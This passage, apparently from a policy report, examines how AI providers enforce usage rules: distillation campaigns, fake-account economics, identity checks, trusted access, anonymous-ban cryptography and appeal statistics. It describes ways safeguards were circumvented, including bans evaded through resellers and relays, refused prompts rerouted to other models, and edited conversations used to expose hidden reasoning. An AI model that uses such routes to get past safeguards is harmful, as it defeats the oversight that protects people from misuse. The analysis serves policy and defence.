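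On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called American distillation allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It was responding to a US security agencies' advisory from the day before, which named six Chinese companies. Anthropic's report came out the day after the ministry's statement, so the ministry was not responding to it.

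Another Chinese authority seems to have taken part of that report seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the country's internet regulator is investigating whether the two companies passed sensitive user data to Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies and had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. The investigation does not establish that anyone forwarded user data, but it suggests that the regulator has not ruled this out.

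Distillation is also not illegal in itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as common around the world, and Chinese officials defended it to American officials in July as a standard technique. One American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic objects more narrowly to companies that use false identities and stolen cards to obtain answers its terms don't let them use for training.

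### The biology platform that came back

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a virus that causes severe fever and joint pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because a military institute was due to carry out the work, although the application looked civilian.

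The request had come from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. It sent its traffic through servers in the United States and used a zero-data-retention service. The platform's developers also used accounts from resellers for their own programming.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists had continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-data-retention contracts.

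The ban missed the scientists partly because it applied to the operator's accounts, and they came in through somebody else's. Anthropic would have needed its business partners to recognise and block the same users, which would have been difficult without stored prompts.

The filter had more effect than the ban. It blocked all the exchanges connected to the original request, and the platform's developers responded by routing to more permissive models from other companies any prompts that Claude would refuse. This protected Claude from misuse but may not have stopped the research. Claude also later helped edit some of the project's papers, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

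Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. The case is still a useful test of persistent enforcement, because the company had identified the operator, acted with outside help and kept watching afterwards.

### What a banned account costs per request

An operator who expects bans can treat accounts as a running expense. If an account costs *A* and serves *n* requests before the provider closes it, then the cost of accounts per request is

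*c* = *A*/*n*

The operator also pays normal usage fees, unless free credit or a stolen card covers them. The September report gives enough detail to estimate *n* for three campaigns. The last two columns show the cost at two illustrative account prices.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account | Cost per request at $0.10 an account | Cost per request at $5 an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
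| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | 0.18 cents | 9 cents |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 267 | 0.04 cents | 1.9 cents |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 | 0.004 cents | 0.18 cents |

These estimates are rough. The requests were counted over a fixed period, such as ten days, and some accounts may have been active before or after it. Other customers may have used the same accounts, in which case *n* is too low. The Zhipu figure covers only requests that cleaned up Claude's reasoning for use as training data. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, and if all of them passed through the 273 accounts, the accounts averaged about 11,000 each.

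A low average is also hard to interpret. Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, about as many as a casual user might send. Anthropic may have closed the accounts quickly, which would be a success for enforcement, or Moonshot may have evaded enforcement by spreading its traffic thinly so that no account stood out.

The formula shows what a provider can change. If each request has a chance *q* of getting the account closed, the account lasts 1/*q* requests on average, and the cost per request becomes *A* × *q*. Doubling the price of an account therefore has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. Linking accounts also helps, because if one detection closes 10 equally busy accounts, the operator loses 10 times as much.

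### What fake accounts sell for

For *A*, the best public evidence comes from markets for social media and other online accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in 2025, tracks how much sellers charge to pass the text-message check on hundreds of platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

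An account farm can buy phone numbers from whichever country sells them cheapest. If a provider accepts numbers from every country, the high price of Japanese numbers therefore gives it little extra protection. The provider could require the phone number, address and payment card to be from the same country, but this would also block students abroad and people who have recently moved.

The phone check is only part of what an AI account costs, since the account may also need a payment card, a clean address and some history. Sellers can ask much more for finished accounts, but their asking prices aren't always reliable. One seller quoted Okta's researchers $40 for an account at the AI video service, but the account was only a free trial and the seller had a record of cheating customers.

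### Who stops and who pays

Suppose a student wants five answers that a chatbot won't give, and a replacement account costs $5 and takes an hour's work. Each answer then costs $1 and takes 12 minutes. The student may also have to find a seller, pay in cryptocurrency and risk losing the money. Bans are probably most effective against the many people who will give up at that point.

A reseller has a reason to continue after bans because it can pass their cost on to its customers. Bans raise its prices and interrupt its service, so customers who came for a discount may leave. Those with no legal access at any price are more likely to stay.

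A large company can treat the cost of replacing banned accounts as a routine expense. If Alibaba had lost 10 pools of 5,000 accounts at $5 each, it would have spent $250,000 on replacements, or about 0.17 cents for each of its 151 million exchanges. That is probably far less than the computing behind each answer is worth. Keeping a reserve pool also removes most of the delay, which might otherwise matter more to the company than the money.

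Anthropic has also tried to make each answer less useful to a company that copies it. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, and since Fable 5.1 new API accounts can't alter earlier parts of a conversation to expose its full reasoning. Stricter filters can have the same effect. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but the safeguards interfered so much that it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. This kept Zhipu away from Fable without Anthropic having to recognise every account.

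Cost per request is a poor guide when a few answers are enough to do serious harm. The Tumbler Ridge attacker needed only one new account. A scientist who wants help with a dangerous virus might pay hundreds of dollars for a single good answer, so no plausible account price would deter them. To stop such people, a provider has to rely on filters or on identity checks that account sellers can't easily pass in bulk.

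### Action against the suppliers

A provider can also try to disrupt the proxy market instead of banning the market's customers one at a time. In January 2026 Google moved against IPIDEA, which it considered one of the largest residential proxy networks in the world. It took legal action to take down domains used to control the relays, and protected Android phones against apps that contained the network's software. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 of the attacker groups it tracks use IPIDEA's addresses. It estimated that its action had removed millions of devices from the network. That estimate measures the reduction in supply, but doesn't show how much proxy prices rose or how many attackers switched to another supplier.

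In an older experiment, *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over 10 months and used them to learn how the sellers registered accounts. Twitter then closed about 95% of the several million accounts the researchers had identified as the sellers' stock. Right afterwards, about 90% of newly bought accounts didn't work. Two weeks later, only about half didn't work, because the sellers had adapted and restocked.

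Smaller services depend on other companies, which may not help. Okta told Cloudflare, Amazon, Google and Anthropic about the resellers it had found. Cloudflare put a warning in front of one reseller's website, but as of 16 July it had declined to act against a second domain the same reseller used. Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys, login credentials tied to a device, because it has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells this technology, and fraudsters have had little reason to defeat passkeys while so many services accept an email address.

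Pressure on a supplier may last longer when the provider can keep applying it at sign-up. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues found that the price of fake Google accounts fell by 30% to 40% while sellers verified them with free internet phone numbers. The decline lasted until Google began to penalise numbers from the phone companies that sellers used most. An AI provider could do the same, but this would make it harder for those companies' honest customers to open an account.

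## Identity checks and trusted access

Account farms can buy phone numbers for a few cents, but a passport belongs to one person and takes weeks to replace. AI companies have therefore begun to ask some users for identity documents. The companies use these documents to decide whether a suspicious account may stay open and to give trusted users capabilities that they withhold from everyone else.

### What happens in a check

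Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. Its help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes the procedure as of August. Users photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie with a phone. Persona Identities, an outside verification company, collects the images. Identity verification software typically checks for signs of forgery, tests whether the selfie shows a live person and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Organisations also have to give their legal name, address and registration number.

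In April, people could take the selfie with a computer's webcam, according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of earlier versions of the page. By August the page mentioned only phones. Anthropic gave no reason for the change, but people can fairly easily feed a computer fake video in place of the webcam feed.

Persona keeps the images. Anthropic can open them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them to its own systems. Anthropic also sets how long Persona may keep them, but the help page doesn't state the period. The data may include the document's image and number, the user's date of birth, a photo or video, a template of the user's facial geometry and the result of the check, according to a clause of Anthropic's privacy policy reproduced on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies'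 terms.

The document number and the face template could be very useful against ban evasion, because someone who opens a new account still has the same face. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to use verification data to investigate abuse, but the company has not said whether it compares new documents with those of banned users. Without that comparison, a check confirms only that a real person agreed to appear on camera.

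### When Anthropic asks for identification

An Anthropic spokesperson said in April that the identity checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today (2026). In September Anthropic named two such signs, the unauthorised resale of Claude and use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. Users may also be asked to verify their identity when they open certain features or during "routine platform integrity checks", so a request alone doesn't mean Anthropic suspects them.

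An account can still be banned after its user passes the identity check. In April the help page listed use by people under 18 among the reasons for a ban after verification. A 16-year-old could therefore pass with a genuine passport and then lose the account because the passport shows their age.

An identity check still harms far fewer innocent users than an immediate ban. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts as probable resellers, and 2,000 of them belong to innocent people. If 85% of the innocent users pass the check, the provider wrongly closes 300 accounts instead of 2,000. Those 300 will include people who have no suitable document or don't want to hand one over, and the provider can't tell them from resellers who gave up.

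### The citizenship checks that Anthropic did not announce

In June 2026 many people thought Anthropic was about to check its users' citizenship. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

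A new privacy policy with the clause about identity documents was due to take effect on 8 July. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want the documents so it could bring the models back. That would have made sense, because a company that knew its users' nationalities could have cut off only foreign users.

But Anthropic had published the policy on 8 June, a day before it released Fable 5 and four days before the order. The clause mentions age and identity, not citizenship. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* also limits the changes to consumer accounts, so they would not have identified the many people who use Claude through an employer or another company's app. Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who explained the hidden markers in Claude Code, called the checks "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out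 that most American driving licences don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic planned citizenship checks. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, then relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide. A similar order could still lead to citizenship checks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

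### OpenAI's trusted access programmes

Trusted access uses identity to recognize legitimate users instead of abusers. A provider that can't tell professionals from abusers by their flagged activity can invite the professionals to identify themselves. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it gave the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to attack it.

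The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. As of November 2026, OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and be at least 18. The programme is not open in every region. Blue users get fewer refusals on security work from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable Astra keeps its normal safeguards unless the user has Red access. Organisations apply separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, they need further approval and must connect from an approved IP address.

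Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. The key's secret must be impossible to copy to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Existing members had until 1 October to comply. The requirement makes a trusted account much harder to steal with a fake login page. It does less to stop a member who logs in and then relays other people's prompts, or malware that copies the session token after login.

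The rules can also shut out legitimate members. Members who turn off the required security settings can lose trusted access and have to repeat the identity check, and those who lose every login method and recovery key may lose their account permanently. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue members and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

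Even after approval, members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI can still block or reroute a request that looks dangerous.

OpenAI announced the Life Science Research Special Access Program in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. The program offered a less restricted model to vetted institutions rather than to individuals. OpenAI said it would consider each institution's intended use and its biosafety and security controls. An institution can provide evidence that it has a safety committee and a suitable laboratory, which is information a passport doesn't contain.

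Anthropic has made similar exemptions since at least May 2025. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff manually vet customers who need a model without the filters for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They look at whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch for stolen API keys, especially those of exempt organisations, because those keys would give a thief access to an unfiltered model.

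### What happens to people who stay outside

Trusted access also changes the chance that a flagged person who hasn't joined is an abuser. In the earlier example, there were 100,000 professionals and 10,000 abusers among 100 million requesters, and someone with three flags in three requests had a 9% chance of being an abuser. Suppose 90% of the professionals join a trusted access programme, and 5% of the abusers also get in.

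| Group | Professionals | Abusers | Chance that a requester with three flags in three requests is an abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the programme | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Members | 90,000 | 500 | 0.6% |
| Everyone else, after the programme | 10,000 | 9,500 | 45% |

The provider can now relax its filters for members and has a much better reason to restrict flagged outsiders. But 10,000 professionals are still outside the programme, and some will be students, hobbyists or people in regions it doesn't serve. They behave as before, but their flags now count heavily against them because their colleagues have joined the programme. The 500 abusers inside are a smaller group, but each now has a more capable tool.

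### Anthropic's case for checking institutions

Anthropic argues that advanced biology needs trusted access because a classifier can't determine a user's intent. In one of its cases, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour and included the hypothesis, the experiments and the doses. The plan was to find a viral gene that disables part of the immune system and delete it to weaken the virus. The filter allowed the work because of this aim, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve the gene or transfer it to another virus.

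A stricter filter would have stopped this project, but also a great deal of vaccine research. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes, backed by signals about accounts and institutions. A reviewer who knew which laboratory would do the work and who was paying for it could at least make a more informed decision.

The argument against filters is stronger than the argument for identity checks. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, at least one of them in a credible institution, and an identity check would have confirmed this. Anthropic was worried about their links to certain states and, in one case, to a military institute, so a trusted access programme would have had to judge the institution and its government. It would exclude some scientists because of their employer's or country's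 conduct.

An honest applicant may not know the real purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Working at a reputable institution doesn't guarantee that an applicant is trustworthy. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

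Defenders of trusted access can reply that it doesn't need to determine a user's intentions. A scientist who has given a name and an employer has much more to lose than someone with a disposable email address, and investigators know where to start if something goes wrong. This is a good argument for most people, but it is weaker for someone whose government approves of the work.

### Borrowed, stolen and forged identities

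An identity check can fail even if the provider's judgement is sound. In 2024 a reporter for the news site 404 Media bought an image of a fake identity document for $15 and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's check. Requiring a live selfie makes this harder because the seller also needs a matching face, but the simplest workaround is to pay a real person to take the selfie. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that sellers in China were offering accounts verified through World ID, a system that scans people's eyes, for as little as $30.

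If each fraudulent account in the distillation campaigns had cost $30, Moonshot would have paid about 54 cents per request for accounts alone, because each account made only about 56 requests. Zhipu, with about 2,800 requests per account, would have paid about one cent. Identity checks would therefore raise the cost per request much more for operators who send few requests through each account than for those who send many. A provider can narrow that difference by quickly banning busy accounts.

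If the provider keeps a record of documents or faces, each ban also stops the operator from using that person's identity again. The operator then has to keep recruiting people, which is slower than ordering phone numbers. But this also punishes victims of identity theft and people who rented out their identity, who may be poor and may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

### People who can't or won't show a document

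In 2022 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official identification. Many more have documents that Anthropic wouldn't accept. An asylum seeker may have only an expired passport and a temporary paper permit, and both are on Anthropic's list of unsuitable documents.

Others have identity documents but have good reasons not to share them. A dissident may fear that a government will demand the records, and Anthropic does hand over verification data when the law requires it. Someone who asks a chatbot about leaving a violent partner may not want those questions stored with their legal name.

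Providers can reply that they check only a few users and the rest can remain pseudonymous, which is a fair defence of the system Anthropic described in April. But the burden will fall disproportionately on people who need to hide, because a dissident using a VPN from an unsupported country looks exactly like the accounts Anthropic wants to check.

### When identity documents leak

In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, announced that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed images of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Many of them had sent in the documents, as Discord asked, to appeal a decision about their age.

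Governments lose identity data too. Anthropic reports that a group linked to Russian espionage, which used Claude in its attacks, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Victims can't change their date of birth or face the way they can cancel a stolen card within minutes.

Anthropic's arrangement avoids one weakness in the Discord case because its staff can view a document on Persona's platform and don't need to collect a second copy by email when someone appeals. But Persona also works for other companies, including OpenAI, Reddit and LinkedIn, according to Gizmodo, so a breach at Persona could affect many companies' customers at once. Gizmodo also reports that Discord dropped a plan to use Persona after researchers found that Persona had checked people's biometric data against government watchlists.

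Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect face measurements without proper consent, and Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The safest way to limit this legal risk is to delete the images after the check and keep only the result. But a provider that keeps only the result can't recognise a banned person who comes back with the same passport.

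### How to ban someone without knowing who they are

Cryptographers have worked on this conflict for about two decades. They want a provider to be able to exclude a person permanently without learning the person's name or linking their visits. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that the person doesn't already have a credential. The person's phone creates a secret number *x*, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
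2. At the start of each session, the phone sends the AI provider a new token made from *x*. It also proves that the issuer has signed the secret behind the token.
3. If the provider finds misuse in a session, it adds that session's token to a public blocklist.
4. Before the next session, the phone proves that its secret did not produce any token on the list. A banned person's phone can't do this.

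These steps use zero-knowledge proofs, which show the provider that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider never sees *x*, and the issuer doesn't learn where the person uses the credential.

BLAC, a design that Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith published in 2007, shows how the tokens can work. For each session the phone picks a random number *s* and sends the pair (*s*, *t*), where

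*t* = H(*s*)^*x*

H turns *s* into an element of a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise an element to the power *x* but practically impossible to recover *x* from the result. Two tokens from the same phone look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the phone's secret, *x*. To show that it didn't produce a blocked token (*s*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ), the phone proves that H(*s*ᵢ)^*x* is different from *t*ᵢ.

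The phone has to make a proof for every token on the list, so a long list slows the system. If each proof took a millisecond, a list of 100,000 tokens would delay every session by 100 seconds.

### Nymble

*Nymble* (Johnson, Kapadia, Tsang and Smith, 2007) is much faster, but requires users to trust two intermediaries. It was designed to let websites such as Wikipedia block individual abusers who came through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, without blocking all of Tor.

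The first intermediary sees the user's IP address and turns it into a pseudonym, but doesn't know which website the user wants to visit. The second sees the pseudonym and the website, but not the address. It gives the user a series of tickets, one for each short period of the day. It makes them from a chain of secret values in which each value produces the next:

*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*v*ᵢ), ticketᵢ = *g*(*v*ᵢ)

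The functions *f* and *g* are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a user misbehaves, the website sends the ticket to the second intermediary and gets back the chain's current value. The website can then compute and refuse the user's remaining tickets for that day, but it can't work out the earlier ones, so the user's past visits stay private.

If the two intermediaries worked together, they could identify the user. The original design also limited people by IP address, so everyone behind a shared address could be blocked because of one abuser. An abuser could return by using a second address or waiting until the block expired at the end of the day. An AI company would need to enrol users with something scarcer than an IP address, which again raises the question of who checks that each person enrols only once.

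### Personhood credentials and zk-promises

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, proposes that an issuer give each person at most one credential, perhaps after checking a passport or meeting them in person. The credential would produce a different pseudonym for each service. A banned user would return to Claude under the same pseudonym, but Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't compare their records to discover that they shared a customer.

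This is close to the single pseudonym per community that Friedman and Resnick considered. It gives up some of the privacy in the four steps above, because the provider can link all of a person's visits to its own service. In return, the provider can keep a reputation score and look for patterns across conversations.

*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg, Kailad and Miers, 2024) is designed to let a provider update a user's misuse record without linking the user's sessions to one another. The user's phone stores the record, which could include a count of flags and any ban. In each session, the phone gives the provider a one-time code for changing the record. If a reviewer later decides that the session broke the rules, the provider publishes the code with an instruction such as "add one flag".

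Before the next session, the phone has to apply any such instructions and prove that it has done so. It can't reuse an older copy of the record with fewer flags, because each version works only once. The phone can then prove, for example, that the record has fewer than three flags without revealing the exact number. An instruction could also remove a flag after a successful appeal or let old flags expire.

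### What is in use and what stands in the way

Parts of this technology are already in wide use. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to send websites Privacy Pass tokens to show that the devices are probably genuine. World, the project behind World ID, had enrolled more than 10 million people by 2025 and can give each app a separate pseudonym for the same person. Google Wallet can prove that someone is over 18 without disclosing their name, and European Union countries have to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These systems mostly check simpler facts, such as whether someone is an adult or a unique person. The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe still rely on ordinary documents, and systems like zk-promises remain research prototypes.

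Lost phones are one obstacle. If the issuer replaces a lost credential with a new secret, a banned person can report a loss and start again, but if it refuses, an honest person who loses a phone loses access for good. The issuer could keep a backup of the secret and restore it, but then it could also recognise that person's tokens. Issuing replacements only once a year would limit the abuse but make honest people wait a long time.

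Nobody can guarantee one credential per person. People with two nationalities can have two passports, and a corrupt official can enrol people who don't exist. Credentials can also be rented, just like verified accounts. Renters may be even harder to detect with credentials because the provider has no face to compare, although a lasting ban would give owners more reason to hesitate before renting theirs out.

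Anonymity at login also achieves little if the rest of the service reveals who users are. Subscribers who pay by card give the provider their name, as do users who ask Claude to improve their CV. The provider would need private payments and some way to hide IP addresses before the credential made much difference.

The hardest problem is misuse that builds up over many conversations. If sessions are unlinkable, the provider can't put together the pieces of a decomposition attack. It could use zk-promises to count the flags on each piece, but a careful attacker's pieces don't trigger any. Giving each user one pseudonym per service would let the provider connect the pieces. That may be worth the loss of privacy for dangerous biology, but it probably isn't for someone who wants help with homework or a divorce.

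## Notice, reasons and appeal

A provider will sometimes restrict the wrong person, whatever method it uses to identify users. Some of the people wrongly restricted could clear themselves with a sentence, such as "my flatmate sent that" or "I own that television", but only if the provider tells them what it thinks they did and someone considers their reply.

### What a fair procedure includes

Due process is the procedure an authority must follow when it punishes someone. Courts developed the idea for governments, and a company can't hold a trial for every account. A reasonable version for an AI service has five parts:

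- a rule the user could have known in advance
- notice that the provider has imposed a restriction
- reasons specific enough to answer
- a penalty that fits both the misconduct and the strength of the evidence
- review by someone who can reverse the decision

The Santa Clara Principles, which digital-rights groups and academics wrote in 2018, set similar standards for social networks. They ask companies to name the exact rule a user broke, explain how they detected the breach, and have appeals decided by people who took no part in the first decision.

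If notice, reasons or appeal is missing, the other two can be nearly useless. On OpenAI's developer forum, horiyuko157, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, complained of a warning that didn't identify the activity behind it. The user said they had only written web pages in HTML and CSS, and asked which request had triggered the warning and which rule it broke. In reply, support guessed that an HTML editor the user had built might have resembled cyber misuse, pointed to the appeal form, and added that "detailed detection information may not always be available". The user had notice and a right to appeal, but without reasons could only make a general denial.

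### How much to tell a banned user

The main argument for saying little about why an account was closed is that abusers can use the reasons to evade detection. If OpenAI tells a reseller that it closed an account because of the payment card, the reseller can replace that card on 299 other accounts before OpenAI finds them.

A provider can usually describe the conduct without describing the signal that revealed it. A notice such as "On 21 October you asked for help extracting a television's software" gives the user almost no new information, and lets them explain whose television it was. This works less well for bans based on links between accounts, because the signal is most of the evidence. The provider could still say "we think a person we banned runs this account", and that person's flatmate, if wrongly banned, could then offer to prove that they are someone else.

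Scale is another argument for giving banned users less explanation and less opportunity to appeal. Anthropic banned over 11 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and many of them were probably fakes whose operators would gain more from an explanation than any honest user would. An operator with 5,000 accounts could also have a chatbot write a plausible appeal for each one.

Bans affect paying customers as well as fake accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 filing to go public that customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Those customers may well have deserved to lose access, but many were paying for a service they used, so a ban would interrupt real work.

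Part of the case for more explanation is that people now keep their work in these accounts. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an indignant Chinese news report, relays a programmer's story about a team that used Claude to reorganise its code. The team had built more than ten projects in Claude, with a record of its design decisions, and found one Monday that it had lost access. It sent in its business licence and proof of its development work, and got a standard refusal with no explanation. Another developer lost a paid account on 3 October. Anthropic told them only that they had violated the usage policy, and answered a second appeal by saying the decision was final. Both stories come only from the users, and Anthropic may have had evidence they didn't mention.

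Customers also have few alternatives, since only a handful of companies offer the most capable models. Some mistakes are visible only to the user. For example, a reviewer who sees a request to bypass a login screen can't tell from the text whether the device belongs to the person asking.

A good appeals process can help the provider too. If it restores innocent users' accounts within a day, a wrongful ban does much less harm, so the provider can act on weaker evidence. The provider has to be more certain before banning anyone if the process rejects most innocent users' appeals.

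### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. It published figures for the two previous half-years in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The newest figures, released on 23 July (Anthropic, 2026), are far larger.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
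|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

It is tempting to read the last column as the share of bans that were mistaken, or to conclude, as 新智元 does, that appeals are almost pointless because about nine in ten fail. The figures support neither claim. They don't show how many innocent people never appealed, how many guilty ones did, or how often the reviewers were wrong. Two very different situations would produce the same published numbers for early 2026:

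| | Few mistakes, good review | Many mistakes, poor review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken bans | 60,000 | 700,000 |
| Innocent users who appeal | 42,000 (70%) | 140,000 (20%) |
| Innocent users who win | 42,000 (100%) | 42,000 (30%) |
| Share of all bans that were mistaken | 0.5% | 6.1% |

In the first case, nearly every failed appeal came from someone who had broken the rules, while in the second, about 98,000 came from innocent people. Anthropic could narrow the range by having a separate team recheck a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

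Fake accounts also make the error rate per account misleading. If account farms ran 95% of the 11.4 million banned accounts, the other 570,000 belonged to ordinary users. If all 42,000 reversals went to ordinary users, at least 7% of the bans on ordinary users were mistakes, even though Anthropic reversed only 0.37% of all bans.

The jump in 2026 is hard to explain. Bans rose almost eightfold, appeals rose nearly as much, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The share of bans that led to an appeal stayed at about 3.5%, but it should have dropped if the extra bans had fallen almost entirely on bots that never appeal. Either the new bans affected real people about as often as the old ones, or bot operators had started to appeal in bulk. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, became better at finding them, or both.

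Anthropic's ban figures may not be comparable from one half-year to the next. Both 2025 reports listed only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. Since January 2026, Anthropic has also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. It may have begun to count other kinds of bans, or it may only have described the same ones more fully. It doesn't break down bans by reason or say how long appeals take.

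If a person spent ten minutes on each appeal, reviewing 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or the work of about 74 people for half a year. Checking all 11.4 million bans in advance would take about 2,100 people over the same period. A large AI company could clearly afford to have a person decide every appeal, but it has a better excuse for letting software make the initial decision to ban.

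### The reverse engineer and the television

A case from October 2026 shows how an unclear rule can lead to a ban. People had begun using AI tools to reverse engineer their own electronics (take them apart to work out how they function), for example to remove advertising from a television. A security researcher known as log4j used OpenAI's Codex to reverse engineer a 2025 Samsung television and published the work. Two days later, on 23 October, OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "cyber abuse".

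新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. The researcher lost about $500 in credit and insisted they had never used OpenAI's models to hunt for malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits. On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised and restored access.

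Koebler (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that other users had received warnings or restrictions after asking Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. Koebler saw a pattern of AI companies protecting device manufacturers from their customers. But Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that Codex users were free to reverse engineer.

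The apology fits Gogineni's explanation better, at least for this account. But the email, as 新智元 describes it, mentioned neither reverse engineering nor any change of policy. 机器之心 later reported that the company's apology included a statement that OpenAI had never banned reverse engineering, but that statement seems to have come from Gogineni's post. Users who wanted to know the rule therefore had to rely on an engineer's remark on social media.

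It is also unclear whether the appeal process or the publicity led to the account's return. The ban caused an uproar among programmers, and a public complaint also preceded the return of Belo's 60 accounts in April. A user with the same television but few followers might have waited longer than 11 days.

### The suspensions of June and the closures of November

OpenAI corrected a different kind of mistake much faster. On 5 June 2026, some users couldn't get into their accounts. At 13:26 UTC the company announced that it was investigating, and listed login and several versions of Codex as affected. It didn't say until 15:19 that "an issue" had caused it to suspend accounts incorrectly, according to updates preserved in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). For almost two hours, a suspended user who checked the status page would have seen what looked like an ordinary technical fault.

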